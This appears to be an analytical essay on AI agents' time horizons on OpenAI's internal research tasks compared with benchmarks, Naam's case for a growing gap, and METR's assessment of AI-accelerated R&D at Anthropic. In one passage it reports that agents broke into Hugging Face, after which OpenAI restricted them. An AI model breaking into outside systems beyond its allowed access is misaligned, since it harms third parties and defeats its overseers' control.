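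High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the records contain little about deciding what to work on, the messiest part of research. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One claimed credit for the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also reports that the researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

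### A horizon from two bands

The November figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon. The midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale is the geometric mean of its limits, which is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8 hours for the 2-to-4-hour band and √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7 hours for the 4-to-8-hour band. On METR's success curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a human.

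In March, the odds were 0.23/0.77 = 0.30 in the shorter band and 0.13/0.87 = 0.15 in the longer one. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β = 1. The 50% horizon is then 2.8 × 0.30 hours, or about 51 minutes, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, about 13 minutes.

In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the task length now reduced the odds only to 63% of their value, so β was 0.66. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours. Because the curve was flatter, the 80% horizon was an eighth of that, or about 16 minutes, compared with a quarter before.

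In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, a doubling time of 19 months. The odds of success rose in both bands, 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. The 80% horizon grew slowly because the larger improvement on the longer tasks flattened the curve, which held down the estimate for tasks of a few minutes, a length neither band covers.

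Small errors in the October figures would change the 80% horizon a lot. The table varies the success rate on the longer tasks by three percentage points and keeps the rate on the shorter tasks at 46%.

| October success on 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 35% (published) | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 38% | 2.0 hours | 7 minutes |

If the 35% came from 500 independent tasks, its standard error from chance alone would be two points. The October 50% horizon is much more reliable because it lies inside the shorter band. The March estimate of 51 minutes lies outside both bands, and the same three-point changes could move it anywhere between 26 and 73 minutes.

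### Comparing research tasks with clean tasks

For March, a suitable comparison on clean tasks is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 12 hours. For October, it is GPT-6 Astra, if the "working week" that The Information reported means 40 hours at 50% success. Neither comparison is exact, because OpenAI's researchers used OpenAI's own agents and may have had stronger models than the public did. The table's 80% horizons on clean tasks are a fifth of the 50% horizons, the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

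| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 50% horizon | 12 hours | 40 hours |
| Research-task 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Gap factor at 50% | 14 | 18 |
| Clean 80% horizon | 2.4 hours | 8 hours |
| Research-task 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Gap factor at 80% | 11 | 29 |

At 50% success, the gap factor rises only from 14 in March to 18 in October, a change far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone, 5 to 66 hours, is consistent with a March factor anywhere from 6 to 78. At the doubling time of 3.6 months on clean tasks, the two factors correspond to delays of about 14 and 15 months. In October, agents did slightly better on OpenAI's research tasks than o3 had done on METR's tasks at its release a year and a half earlier.

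At 80% success, the gap factor nearly triples, and the delay grows from about a year to a year and a half. This suggests a growing gap, whereas the 50% figures fit a fixed delay. Both sets of figures come from the same four success rates.

### Naam's case for a growing gap

Futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had already argued against an imminent AI takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he used OpenAI's figures and a Google DeepMind chart to argue that benchmarks and forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Google published its chart with the release of Gemini 4 Argon. According to Naam, the chart shows success on internal tasks of different lengths, as OpenAI's does, but it covers only one period, so it can't show whether any gap is growing at Google.

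Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. The resulting benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high for real tasks.

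Exponential growth could make up for even a large fixed gap. Naam points out that a factor of 100 is only seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each. His claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

The calculation from the two bands supports his view at 80% success. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, horizons should double every 3.7 months, and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March should have reached nearly 50 minutes by October instead of 16.

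In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania replies to a critic who had cited METR's horizons and the ECI as evidence for short timelines. He uses Naam's chart to argue that such graphs can mislead. He relies on the same data as Naam, so his argument isn't a second piece of evidence.

### Whose time, and which requests

Part of the factor of 33 may come from measuring human time differently. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. Naam mentions a difference of up to tenfold and points out that his gaps are larger. But a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of 3.3, or a delay of about six months. The delay would be about ten months with a ratio of five and about three months with a ratio of 18.

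This correction is right only if OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts. In September, OpenAI described them only as the time "a human would take". If they describe a competent programmer who is new to the project, they are already close to METR's, and the full gap remains. OpenAI could settle this by timing some of its researchers on a sample of the tasks. If the ratio is the same across task lengths, the correction changes the size of the gap but not its growth. If the ratio is lower for longer tasks, as METR's small samples suggest, the correction would shrink as horizons lengthen, so it would also affect the gap's growth.

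Impossible requests could affect both. METR tries to include only tasks that people can do, but a researcher may ask for a file that no longer exists or a result that can't be obtained from the data. If a fixed share of OpenAI's requests is impossible for anyone, removing those requests from the two bands gives the following horizons for the rest.

| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
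|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 13 to 16 minutes |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 15 to 26 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 19 to 44 minutes |

If 20% of requests are impossible, the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks doubles every 3.9 months, nearly as fast as on clean tasks, and the 80% horizon doubles every six months instead of every 19 months. Impossible requests matter more as agents improve because they make up a growing share of failures. On two-to-four-hour tasks, they would have accounted for about a quarter of failures in March and more than a third by October.

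Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, and 20% may well be too high. Naam already adjusts for such requests, and writes that the uncertainty about them doesn't change his conclusions much. His adjusted figure happens to equal the unadjusted one from the two bands, so without the adjustment he must find lower success on short tasks than the line through the bands predicts. That would make sense if some requests fail however short they are. These failures show a real weakness in agents if a colleague would have understood the requests despite their vagueness, which is the kind of messiness in question, but not if no person could have carried them out.

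### Changes in what researchers delegate

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can distort the trend in either direction. If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, success rises faster than ability, as in the example with monitoring. If they instead delegate harder work as the models improve, success rises more slowly than ability, and Naam's comparison underestimates progress. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they take humans corrects for greater length, but not for tasks that are vaguer or need more judgement than earlier tasks of the same length.

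Researchers also have less reason to pick tasks carefully when agents take little of their time. Infobae reports that in October each researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and that two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once during peak use. Someone who can start four agents and discard the failures may delegate a request with a one-in-three chance of success. Delegating such requests makes sense, but it lowers the success rate.

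Naam's comparison starts in June, and OpenAI restricted its agents shortly afterwards. On July 20, after agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and later restored it with significant extra restrictions. From August 7, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by a further 59% in the following week. If researchers had to use weaker models for a time, or agents lost access to tools, success rates would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the messiness of the work. OpenAI doesn't report how much the restrictions affected success rates. Starting the comparison in March reduces the influence of these weeks but doesn't remove it.

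Running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks would avoid most of these problems, because the tasks, their estimated lengths and the share of impossible requests would stay the same. OpenAI would have to restore the code and data to their state in March, which may be difficult for large training systems.

### Why the 80% level matters so much

Naam has good reason to look at horizons at 80% success, since an agent that fails half the time needs constant checking. But these horizons are harder to measure than those at 50%, both in real work and on benchmarks.

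Classifier errors shorten measured 80% horizons more than 50% horizons. If the classifier misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, agents have to succeed 87.5% of the time to be credited with an 80% success rate. With β = 1, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by 43% and leaves the 50% horizon unchanged, because the two kinds of error cancel at 50%. In practice, one kind of error may be more common than the other. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so the classifier may count some failures as successes, which would make the true horizons shorter than the measured ones.

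The 80% horizons on clean tasks are unstable too. The Decoder reported that when METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, its 50% horizon was the highest on record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours on the chart that Naam uses. METR had revised its tasks and its curve fitting in the meantime, so the ninefold increase isn't all progress. Still, the 80% horizon had barely moved while the 50% horizon grew, and that didn't reflect a lasting limit on clean tasks. Seven months of the same pattern at OpenAI may not reflect one either.

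Naam also extrapolated beyond the METR chart he uses to get his benchmark figure of about nine hours. Replacing that figure with Mythos Preview's four hours lowers the ratio to OpenAI's 16 minutes from 33 to 15. The true ratio is probably above 15, because OpenAI had better models than Mythos Preview by October.

There is therefore good evidence for a gap of roughly ten- to thirtyfold in measured hours, although part of the gap may come from using experts' time instead of outsiders'. The evidence that the gap is growing depends heavily on the 80% level and on how many requests were impossible to fulfill.

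### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, suggests that agents considerably speed up the development of new models, which would be unlikely if they were of little use for real research. METR worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 staff members. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

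Anthropic tracks progress with the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models.

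Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration as of October to AI use but called this number very uncertain. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If these figures are right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, and AI raised this to 1.9 times, a 1.6-fold increase.

Such an increase doesn't require long horizons at 80% success. If human labour were the only constraint, AI would have to save 38% of it, since 1/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 1.6. An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks and takes up 15 minutes of a researcher's time per attempt would save that much: 46% of the work, minus the 8% spent on instructing it and checking the result. This calculation is generous, because computing power also limits research and people can't delegate all of their work. But it shows that OpenAI's success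 rates and METR's findings at Anthropic can both be right. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work.

Much of METR's evidence is not public. According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. METR's team also disagreed internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

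The public evidence for AI's contribution is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

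Counts of code are also inconclusive. In a July note, METR's Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. The conclusion depends on how easily code can replace other work. With the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated on GitHub, and equal weights for code and human effort, eight times as much code raises output by only 26%.

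Critics offer other explanations for the acceleration. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out spending, which also pays for staff, data and experiments. METR acknowledges that the pace before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

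OpenAI's figures are consistent with catching up. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If AI had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have seen a larger speedup, unless Anthropic uses its agents much better.

METR's assessment also leaves the question of messy work open, because the AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR warns that the AECI may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Faster progress on clean tasks would widen the gap if agents kept improving at their old pace on delegated research. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on clean tasks and every five months on OpenAI's research tasks, the ratio between them at 50% success would double about every 13 months, which is slow enough to go unnoticed in OpenAI's seven months of data.
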